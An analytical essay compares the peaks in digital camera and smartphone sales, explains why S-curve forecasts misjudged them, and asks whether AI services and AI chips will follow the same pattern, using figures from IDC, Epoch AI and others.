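Spending on smartphones kept growing after shipments peaked. It was roughly $410 billion in 2016, based on about $137 billion of iPhone sales from Apple's accounts and about 1.25 billion other phones at IDC's average Android price of $217. IDC's later forecasts imply about $577 billion for 2025 and $638 billion for 2026. From 2016 to 2025, spending rose by about 40 per cent, while shipments fell by about 14 per cent on IDC's count. American consumer prices rose by about a third over those years, so most of the increase in spending was inflation.

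As with cameras, the average price of smartphones rises partly because cheap models disappear. IDC expects the average to rise from about $455 in 2025 to $682 in 2027. Suppose phones under $200 averaged $130 in 2025; the rest then averaged about $690. If neither average changed, the disappearance of so many cheap phones would raise the overall average to about $585, which would account for more than half of the expected increase. This is probably an overestimate, because it treats cheap phones that become more expensive as if they had disappeared.

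A manufacturer that sells mainly cheap phones gains nothing from a higher average price. Xiaomi's shipments fell by 26.4 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC expects some small Android brands to leave the market.

People also spent more through the phones they already had. The analytics firm data.ai estimated that consumers spent about $101 billion in app stores in 2018 and $170 billion in 2021. Spending stayed close to that level through 2023. Apple's revenue from services, which include its share of app sales, online storage and payments from Google for search traffic, rose from about $40 billion in its 2018 financial year to $109 billion in 2025. Its iPhone revenue grew more slowly, from about $165 billion to $210 billion. Not all of the services revenue comes from phones, but much of it depends on how many iPhones are in use and what their owners do with them rather than on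 that year's iPhone sales.

People also spent more time on their phones. Data.ai estimated that users in ten large markets averaged 4.8 hours a day on their phones in 2021, about 30 per cent more than in 2019. The pandemic probably accounts for some of that increase, but the average was still about five hours in 2022, when shipments were more than a fifth below their peak.

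## Could anyone have seen the peaks coming?

Forecasters repeatedly predicted a peak in camera sales, starting years before it happened. Almost all of them got the date wrong, and those who expected a fall expected a gentle one. Peaks are hard to predict partly because early data on an S-curve contain very little information about its ceiling.

### Two ceilings, one beginning

Suppose two new services each have 0.1 billion users and grow along logistic curves with k equal to 1 per year. One will level off at 2 billion users and the other at 6 billion. The last column of the table adds a service that will also level off at 6 billion, but with k equal to 0.9.

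| Years | Ceiling 2 billion, k = 1 | Ceiling 6 billion, k = 1 | Ceiling 6 billion, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 4.29 | 3.62 |

In the formula for new users per year, k × N × (1 − N/L), the ceiling L appears only in the last factor, which starts at 0.95 for a service with a ceiling of 2 billion users and 0.98 for one with a ceiling of 6 billion. If both have the same k, their user numbers differ by less than 6 per cent after a year, which could easily be within the error of a user count. The gap is obvious after three years, but by then the smaller service has passed half its ceiling and its new users per year have peaked.

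A forecaster also has to estimate k from the same data. The services in the first and last columns have almost the same user numbers for the first two years, when both reach 0.56 billion. But new adoption will peak about one year after that for the first service and two and a half years after that for the last.

### Fitting the curve anyway

Fitting a statistical model doesn't solve this problem. Estimates of how many people will eventually adopt a product are often close to the number who have already adopted it when the data end, which can make the product look nearly saturated long before it is. To explain why, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, fitted the Bass model of first purchases to twelve innovations and refitted it as they added later years of data.

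On average, when the observed number of adopters was 10 per cent higher, the estimated ceiling was about 5 per cent higher. So a forecaster who expects 200 million eventual buyers after 100 million people have bought would tend to expect 210 million after 110 million people have bought.

Van den Bulte and Lilien then tried the same thing on simulated data for which the Bass model was correct, and the estimates drifted by about as much. In realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20 per cent too low and the imitation coefficient q 30 per cent too high. A short, noisy series doesn't contain enough information to settle all the coefficients at once. When they tried a more flexible model on six innovations, the estimates drifted more. However, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that the drift can go in opposite directions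 depending on how skewed the adoption curve is.

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the uncertainty of logistic fits by fitting some 35,000 curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb, given in Modis (1994), *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, applies when the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent. The error in the ceiling will then be under 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence level as 95 per cent.)

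In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Modis warned that all programs for fitting S-curves are biased towards a low ceiling. He usually makes several fits and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later.

The rule doesn't help much in predicting a peak, because first purchases have already peaked by the time the data cover half the curve. A forecaster also can't be sure the data cover half the curve without knowing the ceiling. Even with the correct ceiling, the forecaster still wouldn't know replacement sales.

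### The camera forecasts

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2005 | IDC | Peak of 94 million in 2006, then 82 million by 2009 | 106 million in 2006, 131 million in 2007 |
| Summer 2006 | IDC | Flat at 111 million in 2009, falling from 2010 | 141 million in 2010 |
| Early 2007 | IDC | Shrinking by 2011 | Fell in 2011 |
| Later in 2007 | IDC | 138 million in 2011 | 115.5 million* |
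| May 2008 | IDC | More than 160 million in 2012 | 98.1 million* |
| January 2011 | iSuppli | First fall in 2014, to 135 million | 43.4 million* |
| February 2011 | CIPA | 131 million in 2011 | 115.5 million* |
| February 2012 | CIPA | 117.3 million in 2012 | 98.1 million* |

The outcomes marked with an asterisk are CIPA's counts, which are lower than IDC's. For 2010, CIPA counted 121.5 million cameras and IDC 141 million, according to Smart Photography's *Global Digital Still Camera Market Shares For 2010* (2011). If the same ratio held in 2012, IDC would have counted about 114 million, still far below its forecast.

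Early forecasts relied heavily on household ownership. In 2004, 41 per cent of American households had a digital camera, and the Photo Marketing Association, a trade body, expected sales to peak in early 2007 (Reviewed, 2005). InfoTrends expected North American sales to peak in 2006, at just under 28 million cameras (Goldstein, 2005, *26 Million Cameras Sold in North America in 2005*). InfoTrends director Ed Lee said that most of the market now consisted of people considering a second camera or a replacement (Reviewed, 2006). By the summer of 2006, half of American and Japanese households owned a digital camera, and the IDC analyst Chris Chute said that the market was reaching saturation (TIME, *The Digital Camera Fights for Survival*).

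This reasoning was sound for first purchases, but owners were replacing their cameras faster than the forecasters expected. IDC found that households with cameras still had an average of 1.4, and concluded that faster turnover explained the strong sales of 2007 (TWICE). Sales were also growing quickly in Asia. IDC later put 2008 sales, apparently for the United States alone, at 40.4 million, far above the peak InfoTrends had forecast for all of North America. In early 2010, Chute still described the market as very mature, now with three or four cameras per household (FutureFive), but shipments set a record that year.

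In early 2007, IDC correctly forecast that the market would start shrinking by 2011, but it also expected growth to slow to 8 per cent in 2007 (Los Angeles Times' *Digital camera sales slump seen*). Sales grew by 24 per cent that year, so IDC raised its forecasts. By May 2008 it expected growth until 2012, because repeat buyers were upgrading and people seemed to be starting to replace cameras regularly, as they did mobile phones (IDC, 2008). By then, IDC's various forecasts had dated the start of the decline to 2007, 2010 and 2011, so getting one date right isn't strong evidence of skill.

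### A rival that forecasters could see

Forecasters knew about camera phones. Nisselson (2003), in *Why Will Wireless Camera Phones Revolutionize the Photography Industry?*, predicted that the phones would replace point-and-shoot cameras. IDC argued in its April 2005 forecast that camera makers had become obsessed with features and had left a gap that phones were filling. Imaging Resource's *Digicam market to peak by 2007?* (2005) replied that phone makers were putting cameras in nearly every model and that many owners hardly used them. That was a reasonable objection in 2005, when phone pictures were poor.

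By January 2011, the research firm iSuppli had identified nearly all the causes of the coming fall in camera sales. It said that phones were taking sales from cheap cameras of similar resolution, that extra megapixels had reached diminishing returns, and that owners were waiting longer to replace their cameras because of the economy. It also noted that people were sharing pictures on social networks that couldn't handle large files well, so a better camera gave them little advantage there. Yet it expected three more years of growth and then a fall of 0.6 per cent (Silicon Republic), and its forecast for 2014 was about three times too high.

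CIPA's forecasts were good for interchangeable-lens cameras, which phones couldn't yet replace, but too high for cameras with built-in lenses. For 2011, it forecast shipments of 15.5 million interchangeable-lens cameras and 115.5 million cameras with built-in lenses (Tomkins, 2011, *2010 global digicam sales set new record*). Its members shipped 15.7 million and 99.8 million, respectively. For 2012, its forecast was about 2 million too low for interchangeable-lens cameras and 21 million too high for the others.

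CIPA could also plausibly blame natural disasters for the drop in shipments in 2011. Shipments had risen year on year between June and September, after the Japanese earthquake and before the worst of the Thai floods, and by December they were back to almost 90 per cent of the previous year's level. CIPA took this as a robust recovery and forecast growth for 2012 (Photoxels' *CIPA Forecasts 2012 Camera Shipment*, 2012). The disasters had reduced supply, which made it harder to see that demand was falling too.

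### The smartphone forecasts

In August 2015, IDC forecast that manufacturers would ship 1.9 billion smartphones in 2019 (*Worldwide Smartphone Growth Expected to Slow to 10.4% in 2015*, 2015). Counterpoint Research counted 1.48 billion that year, so the forecast was nearly 30 per cent too high. IDC knew that the Chinese market was maturing, and expected shipments there to grow by only 1.2 per cent in 2015. But it thought that falling prices and new buyers in countries such as India would keep the world total growing.

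A month later, Ranjit Atwal of Gartner said that users were keeping their devices longer or not replacing them at all (Gartner, 2015). This was an early sign of the slower replacement that later held smartphone sales down, but he was talking about computers, tablets and phones together, so it was not a forecast of a smartphone peak.

The camera writer Thom Hogan came closer in January 2016. In DSLRBodies' *The Coming Photographic Slowdown*, he predicted that smartphones would probably reach their maximum market penetration that year, and that manufacturers would then depend on replacements. He saw GoPro's poor Christmas sales as a sign that the action camera market was already saturated. He also thought Apple had introduced its plan giving customers a new phone every year partly because it would need fewer new customers if existing ones upgraded more often. He argued that pictures were already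 good enough for the screens people viewed them on, and that most people would need a better camera only if wall-sized displays became affordable.

Shipments peaked in 2017 or 2018, so Hogan predicted the sales peak to within a year or two. He was wrong about penetration, at least worldwide, because subscriptions kept rising for years afterwards. He gave no figures for household ownership and argued mostly by analogy with personal computers and cars.

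Even after the peak, analysts expected growth to return. In August 2019, Gartner (2019) forecast a fall of 2.5 per cent that year and a recovery in 2020, when phones for the faster 5G networks would become widely available. By September it expected a fall of 3.2 per cent and said the market had reached a tipping point, because new technology had limited appeal and people were keeping their phones longer (Gartner, 2019). Shipments fell by 10 per cent in 2020, though the pandemic makes that an unfair test of the 5G forecast.

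### When supply decides

The memory shortage of 2026 caused a different kind of error. IDC revised its forecast for that year four times.

| IDC forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 | Average price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | – | $465 |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +2% | $523 |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | $550 |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | – | $581 |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% | $586 |

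(The first forecast comes from Popal, Reith and Scarsella (2025), *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025*, the second from Popal and Jeronimo (2026), *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, and the fourth from Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. The others come from IDC and Gangwar.)

IDC knew about the shortage in November 2025 but underestimated it. In December it published two pessimistic scenarios, the worse of which was a decline in the high single digits. By February its main forecast was worse than both, and it called precise forecasting "extraordinarily difficult" (*Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes*, 2026).

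Better data on demand would not have fixed this. Even if an analyst in 2025 had known how many people owned a phone, how old each phone was and what every owner would pay for a better one, she would have missed the fall. It depended on how much memory AI data centres would buy and how chipmakers would divide their production.

But she would have underestimated spending. In November 2025, IDC forecast that the 2026 market would be worth $579 billion, and its latest figures imply about $638 billion. Between the two forecasts, expected shipments fell by about 12 per cent while expected spending rose by about 10 per cent.

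Modis would say that such shocks don't count against S-curves. He argues that the curves hold under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that happened during the period the data cover, such as ordinary product launches by competitors. He excludes unprecedented events. This defense of the theory is of limited use to forecasters, who can't know in advance whether the next few years will contain only familiar kinds of events.

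### Which signs gave warning?

Sales growth alone was a poor guide to when camera sales would peak. On IDC's figures, growth slowed from 73 per cent in 2003 to 27 per cent in 2005, which made a peak look close, but growth was back at 24 per cent in 2007. Shipments reported by CIPA fell by 11.6 per cent in the recession of 2009, but then rose by 14.7 per cent to their peak in 2010.

The share of households that owned a device was more useful, because it showed when sales would start to depend on replacements. But it didn't show how often people would replace their devices. Shipments kept growing, with one interruption, for about four years after half of American households owned a digital camera.

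The age of the units that people replace helps to fill that gap, and it correctly indicated the direction of sales in both markets. Camera owners were replacing their cameras sooner in 2007, when sales were growing, while phone owners were waiting longer by 2016, shortly before sales stopped growing. But surveys of replacement buyers would have missed much of the collapse in camera sales, because they exclude people who switch to a phone and never buy another camera.

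Of these signs, only the quality of phone cameras gave reason to expect a collapse, and it couldn't be used to predict the date until very late. A camera maker that had immediately acted on Nisselson's prediction would have missed seven years in which the market mostly grew. A better test would have been to ask people each year, as phones improved, whether they would still pay for a compact camera after just buying a good smartphone.

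## Is an AI product like a camera or a phone?

An AI service differs from a camera or a phone in ways that matter for sales. Users don't own a device that they can keep for another year instead of replacing, and one person can use many times more of the service than she does now. The chips that AI runs on are much more like cameras and phones, so their sales could fall steeply even if people used AI more each year.

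John Naughton compares AI with phones in a Guardian column (2024), *My new iPhone symbolises stagnation, not innovation*, whose full title adds that "a similar fate awaits AI". He had just replaced a five-year-old iPhone, partly for a better camera and a processor that could run the AI features Apple was promising.

Spelled out, an argument from devices to AI needs five steps:

1. People buy the product once and keep it.
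2. Each person needs about one.
3. The product has a limited set of uses.
4. At some point, further improvement stops mattering to most buyers.
5. Sales therefore fall to the renewal level, or below it if a substitute arrives.

Compact cameras fit all five.

### No unit to replace

Most people use AI through a subscription or pay by the token, so they have no replacement cycle. When a provider releases a new model, subscribers usually find it in the same app without buying anything. In the upgrade rule, the cost of switching (P − R) is close to zero, so even a small improvement is worth having. (Providers sometimes reserve their best model for a more expensive plan, which is closer to selling an upgrade.)

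Suppose a phone maker has 1,000 customers who each buy a $900 phone every three years, and an AI provider has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $25 a month. Both companies take in $300,000 a year. If both products stop improving much and phone owners wait four years instead of three to replace their phones, the phone maker's revenue falls to $225,000 a year. The AI provider's revenue doesn't change, because its subscribers have no replacement purchase to postpone.

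But subscribers can leave or pay less. If half of them decide that a $10 plan is good enough, the provider's revenue can fall to $210,000 within a month.

Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download one and keep it. The model never wears out and its developer can't take it back, so it competes with every later model, much as a working phone competes with a new one. It competes more strongly than an old phone does, because new users can also get a copy for almost nothing.

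*The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight models, which users can download, trailed the best closed ones by about four months from January to June 2026. The gap is larger for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months. If closed models stopped improving and open-weight developers kept going, buyers could have an equally good free model within a year, and closed developers would then find it hard to charge extra. A phone maker in the same position would still sell replacements for phones that broke.

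A downloaded model still costs money to use because every token requires chips and electricity, whether the user owns the chips or rents them. A company that switches from a closed model to a downloaded one stops paying the closed model's developer but keeps paying for computing.

### One person, many agents

Most people have little use for a second phone, because they can look at only one screen at a time. But one person can run many AI agents at once, because an agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. Someone can start ten agents in the morning, and all ten will use tokens while she is in a meeting.

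Epoch AI estimates that total use of coding agents by researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has recently doubled about every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI can't have doubled its research staff every month, so nearly all of this growth must be in use per researcher.

These researchers are very different from typical users. They write software, which agents do well, and they presumably don't pay for the tokens. Monthly doubling also can't last long, since a year of it would multiply use by 4,096.

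One limit on how much a person can use AI is the time she needs to check the results. If an agent works for two hours and its user needs 20 minutes to check what it did, she can run about six agents at once. If agents become reliable enough to check in five minutes, she can run 24. Better models can therefore increase how much each person uses AI, while a better phone increases use only slightly.

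### A technology without a fixed purpose

Economists call a technology that spreads across most of the economy a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in 1995 in *General Purpose Technologies*. They identified three features of such technologies: many industries use them, they keep improving, and they make it easier for their users to invent things. Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors.

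The last and least obvious feature is that the technology leads to other inventions. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they often put one large motor where the steam engine had been. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a drive shaft. Inventions like this increase demand for the original technology, which gives its makers a reason to improve it further.

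*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005), a later paper with the same main title, calls electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important general purpose technologies so far. AI looks like another. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge using AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and 17 per cent of biology papers acknowledge using language models. Some of the rise in mathematics may be due to authors becoming more willing to mention that they used AI.

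However, having many uses doesn't protect a product's sales. People use smartphones as maps, wallets, torches and televisions, and they keep finding new uses for them, but smartphone sales stopped growing. A new use rarely requires a new phone or a second flat-fee AI subscription, but a new use of AI adds to the bill when customers pay by the token.

### Use after nearly everyone has it

Electricity is a closer comparison to AI than phones are, because it is a general-purpose technology that people pay for by the unit. In the United States, electricity use per home kept rising for decades after nearly every home was connected.

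| Year | Homes with electricity | Average use per home (kilowatt-hours a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 68% | 550 |
| 1950 | 94% | 1,800 |
| 1970 | nearly all | 7,100 |
| 2010 | nearly all | 11,500 |
| 2022 | nearly all | 10,800 |

(These are rounded figures from the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States* and, for 2010 and 2022, the Energy Information Administration.)

The electricity market was close to saturation in 1950, measured by the number of connections. But use per home nearly quadrupled over the next 20 years as families bought televisions, clothes dryers and air conditioners. Adoption of each appliance followed its own S-curve, and together they kept electricity use growing. Electricity got cheaper during this time, but its quality didn't improve.

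Household spending on electricity rose much less than use. The price of a kilowatt-hour fell from nearly 3 cents in 1950 to just over 2 cents in 1970, while consumer prices rose by about 60 per cent. The average household's electricity bill therefore rose by only about 80 per cent after inflation. Use per home has fallen slightly since 2010, partly because lights and appliances have become more efficient.

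Use doesn't always deepen this much. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) examined how technologies spread between countries over the last two centuries, separating how long a technology took to arrive in a country from how much the country eventually used it. The slides *Technology and Productivity Dynamics* describe their data as covering 25 technologies and 150 countries.

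Over time, the delay before a technology reached poor countries came closer to the delay in rich ones. But the gap in how much they used it grew. In the model of Comin and Mestieri (2018), these two changes account for 80 per cent of the widening of the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. (Their measure of use combines the share of people who have a technology with how much each of them uses it, so it is broader than depth of use.)

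A new AI model can be available in most countries on the day of its release. Judging by earlier technologies, this availability is a poor guide to how much people in each country will use it.

### If buyers stopped caring about improvement

Even if most buyers stopped paying for better AI, sales of AI services wouldn't fall to the level of replacement purchases, because a service doesn't wear out. Spending would depend on the number of users, how much each of them used, and the price.

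A collapse like that of cameras would require a substitute, most likely AI built into products that people already have. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot might get a free assistant on her phone that answers nine in ten of her questions equally well. If the chatbot's better answers to the rest are worth only $5 a month to her, she cancels. She may well ask more questions than before, just as people took more pictures after they stopped buying compact cameras.

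### The optical networking comparison

The technology writer Om Malik accepts that people will lose interest in new AI models but rejects the comparison with phones. In Om.co's *AI models are having their iPhone moment. What's Next?* (2026), he argues that yearly improvements in phones and gains in processor speed slowed, whereas AI is still improving quickly. He prefers to compare AI to optical networking, which carries data as light through glass fibres.

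Malik expects AI to fade into the background, as fibre-optic technology did, and thinks that by 2028 people will have stopped asking which model a product uses. In the mid-1990s, the main links of the internet ran at 45 megabits per second. Engineers then learned to send many signals through one fibre at once, each in a different colour of light. According to Malik, modern systems can carry 51.2 terabits per second over a pair of fibres, about a million times as much. This made YouTube, Netflix and video calls possible, though hardly anyone outside the industry talked about it.

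This is a good argument that use of a technology can keep growing after people stop discussing it. But Malik's figures are for capacity, which can grow faster than use. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre, and most of it was still unused when the boom ended in 2001. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002, although accounting fraud also contributed to WorldCom's collapse.

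The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that internet traffic in the United States was still roughly doubling each year. But network owners already had more capacity than they needed, so they bought much less equipment. Revenue at Ciena, which made the equipment for sending many colours of light through one fibre, fell from $1.6 billion in its 2001 financial year to $283 million in 2003. It didn't pass the 2001 figure until 2011, after the company had bought part of Nortel, a bankrupt rival.

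Ciena's own technology added to the glut by multiplying the capacity of fibre already in the ground. Malik acknowledges that Nortel and Lucent, which built much of the optical network, have faded, and that companies such as Google and Netflix captured the value. He also thinks the shift will hurt the valuations of AI developers and the chip designer Nvidia. His comparison therefore supports the view that AI use will grow, but gives little reason to expect the companies that supply it to benefit.

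AI had no comparable glut in mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But a shortage can turn into a surplus if buyers order equipment for expected growth and demand then grows more slowly.

### AI chips are durable goods

Cloud companies and AI developers buy chips once and use them for years, so the argument from devices applies much better to chips than to the services that run on them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate, and Epoch AI's latest estimate is that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

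Suppose capacity has doubled every nine months for many years. Five years contain about 6.7 doublings, and

2^(5/0.75) ≈ 102,

so there is about 100 times as much capacity as five years ago. Only 1 per cent of all the capacity ever sold is more than five years old. If chips last five years, the other 99 per cent is not yet due for replacement.

Growth has not been this steady. Epoch AI estimates that sales grew about sixfold in 2023. But the result doesn't depend much on the exact rate. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and at that rate the share would be 98 per cent.

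Now suppose that capacity suddenly stops growing and every chip lasts exactly five years. Buyers then need only replace chips as they turn five.

| Year | Computing power sold, as a share of installed capacity |
|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 61% |
| First year without growth | 1.5% |
| Second | 4% |
| Third | 10% |
| Fourth | 24% |
| Fifth | 61% |

Sales fall by 98 per cent in the first year, although all the old capacity is still in use. They recover only when the chips from the boom wear out. Over the five years, sales average 20 per cent of capacity, the renewal level.

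This is an extreme case. If capacity levels off gradually along a logistic curve that starts with the same nine-month doubling, the fall is much smaller. The size of the fall also depends heavily on how long chips last.

| Life of a chip | Sudden stop, first year | Sudden stop, long run | Gradual levelling, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | −84% | −48% | no fall |
| 5 years | −98% | −67% | −15% |
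| 8 years | more than −99% | −79% | −45% |

(The columns for a sudden stop compare sales with the last year of growth, and the last column compares them with the peak year. "Long run" means the renewal level.)

According to Le Bihan and colleagues' overshoot condition, sales fall after a gradual levelling only if chips last longer than about three or four years. Sales could also dip below the renewal level for a time, as sales of nuclear plants did.

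Sales can also fall long before capacity stops growing. Suppose capacity rises from 100 to 250 units in one year and to 375 in the next. Ignoring replacements, buyers add 150 units in the first year but only 125 in the second, so sales fall by 17 per cent. To keep sales level, capacity would have to grow by 60 per cent in the second year, to 400 units.

All these figures are for computing power. The number of chips sold would fall further, because new chips are more powerful than the ones they replace. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

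Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but these signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. AI use could also grow faster than chip purchases. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How long do AI chips last?

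Large technology companies generally assume in their accounts that servers last five or six years. Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment from six years to five at the start of 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry thinks the assumed lives are too long, and estimates that the companies will understate depreciation by a total of $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

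*Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), also argued that AI chips have short lives, citing heat, electrical stress and competition from much faster new chips. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) predicted that running H100s in data centres short of power would be uneconomic "at any rental price" once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were widely available.

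So far, rental prices have risen instead. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The older A100, which Amazon began renting out in 2020, still rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about 40 cents an hour to run.

Chips also seem to fail less often than the short-life view suggests. Zeoli gives annual replacement rates of 0.36 per cent for A100s and 0.82 per cent for H100s in Delta, an American research computer. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analysed Delta's chip errors. The H100 rate is weak evidence because it works out at only two replacements in under five months. Zeoli also notes that Google shut down its last P100s nine years after the model's launch, that Microsoft retired its V100s after eight, and that neither did so because the chips had stopped working.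 Cloud companies buy a model over several years, so many of these chips will have been in service for less time.

This evidence suggests five years is a cautious estimate of how long chips can work. If they last eight years, chip owners' accounts look more reasonable, but chipmakers face a deeper fall in sales when growth ends.

It is harder to estimate how long owners will want to use their chips. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs. Recent rents were set during a shortage. If demand levelled off and the rent for an A100 fell below its running cost, its owner would switch it off before it wore out.

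That wouldn't do much for chip sales, because an owner who switches off chips for lack of customers has no reason to replace them. It might help phone makers, because memory companies would have less reason to favour AI data centres and the prices of low-end phones could come back down.

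## Do buyers still pay for better AI, and does cheaper AI raise spending?

On one large service that publishes its figures, software developers now send most of their tokens to cheap models but spend most of their money on expensive ones. It is less clear whether falling prices raise total spending on AI, because most estimates of the price elasticity are close to one, the value at which spending stays the same when prices fall.

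### Are models already good enough?

*When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares language models with airliners. In the 1960s, Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner, and the slower 747 was a lower priority. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because crossing the Atlantic in half the time wasn't worth the extra cost and noise.

Raffel, a computer scientist, suspects that language models are heading the same way. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of training a frontier model rises about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that spends $10 billion on training this year would spend $250 billion two years from now. He asks when the improvement will stop being worth the cost.

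Raffel also doubts that stronger models help much with everyday requests, such as one for a taco recipe. He describes a case in which the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to fix a small display bug. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better.

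The airliner comparison is about a technology maturing, which can happen while its use grows. Airlines carried more than ten times as many passengers in 2019 as in 1970, in planes that were no faster. But the comparison fits AI poorly on cost. Supersonic flight stayed expensive, while Raffel himself cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate it would fall by seven eighths in two years, so a model that costs too much for most tasks today could be cheap enough for them by the end of 2028.

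Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that because people do most jobs today, software that replaces them needs to be only as capable as a person. He expects demand for training new models to fall and demand for running them to rise, with more of them running on people's own phones and laptops. He thinks AI will follow the path of the personal computer, which people felt less pressure to upgrade once ordinary chips could handle email and video.

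But buyers might pay to have a job done better than people do it now. A patient may want a more accurate diagnosis than any doctor can give. In some jobs, no fixed level of performance is enough. For example, a company that defends computer networks has to keep up with the attackers.

Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, accepts part of the good-enough argument. In Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived*, he says that nobody needs a Nobel laureate's intelligence to appeal a parking ticket. But he expects cheap AI to attract new users and create new habits, which "eventually generate demand for capabilities that only the frontier can satisfy".

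In the same article, the analyst Max Weinbach objects that small models still fail at demanding work. Running a weak model six times may cost almost nothing, but if five of the answers are wrong, someone has to spot them. If each takes five minutes to spot, a person who earns $30 an hour loses $12.50 worth of time on one request. Weinbach thinks almost any user would rather pay $20 a month for a model that is nearly always right the first time.

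### Each task has its own threshold

Raffel and Azhar can both be right, because they have different tasks in mind. Suppose a weaker model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and a stronger one 99.9 per cent. A request for a recipe takes one step, so the two models are about equally useful. A day-long software task might take 200 steps, all of which have to be right:

0.99^200 ≈ 13 per cent

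0.999^200 ≈ 82 per cent

Say the finished software is worth $500 to the user, and checking each attempt takes $100 worth of her time. An attempt by the weaker model is worth about $67 on average, so she loses money even if the model is free. An attempt by the stronger model is worth about $409, so she comes out ahead even if she pays $200 for it.

Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so their success rate doesn't fall this regularly as tasks get longer. But the example shows why a price cut can't always make up for a lack of ability. The weaker model is useless for the software task at any price, though someone who only wants a recipe has little reason to pay more for the stronger one.

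In Adner and Levinthal's model, each buyer requires a minimum level of performance. With AI, each task has its own minimum, and a single buyer may have hundreds of tasks. An AI model can be good enough for most of her requests while the few that need a better one account for most of her spending.

### What buyers choose

The earlier test of whether a product is good enough was to sell a better and a plainer version side by side and see which one people buy. Two services come close to running this test for AI. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from different companies through one connection. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, runs a similar service called AI Gateway, where developers can switch models by changing one line of code.

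Neither service covers people who use ChatGPT or another app directly, and programmers are over-represented on OpenRouter. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study. It uses prices and token counts from OpenRouter and checks many of its findings against records of business customers from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It measures AI models' ability with an index that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

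On OpenRouter, the median token in January 2025 came from a model that scored 0.30 on this index. By the end of the year, the median was 0.44, so buyers moved to better models. But in December, nine tenths of tokens still came from models that scored about 0.6 or less, although the best available model scored above 0.7.

The choice of model depended on the task. Models used for programming scored 0.51 on average, and those used for translation scored 0.32. Developers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens (the text they send to the model) for help with search engine rankings and $0.17 for translation. Demirer and colleagues conclude that buyers pay more for ability where the stakes are high, but legal work, at $0.16, doesn't fit that conclusion.

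The 2026 figures from Vercel show buyers moving towards cheap models much faster.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Change in average price paid per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | – |
| May | – | under 4% | almost +20% |
| June | 29% | under 4% | about 0 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | −13.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% | −23.2% |
| September | over 70% | – | – |

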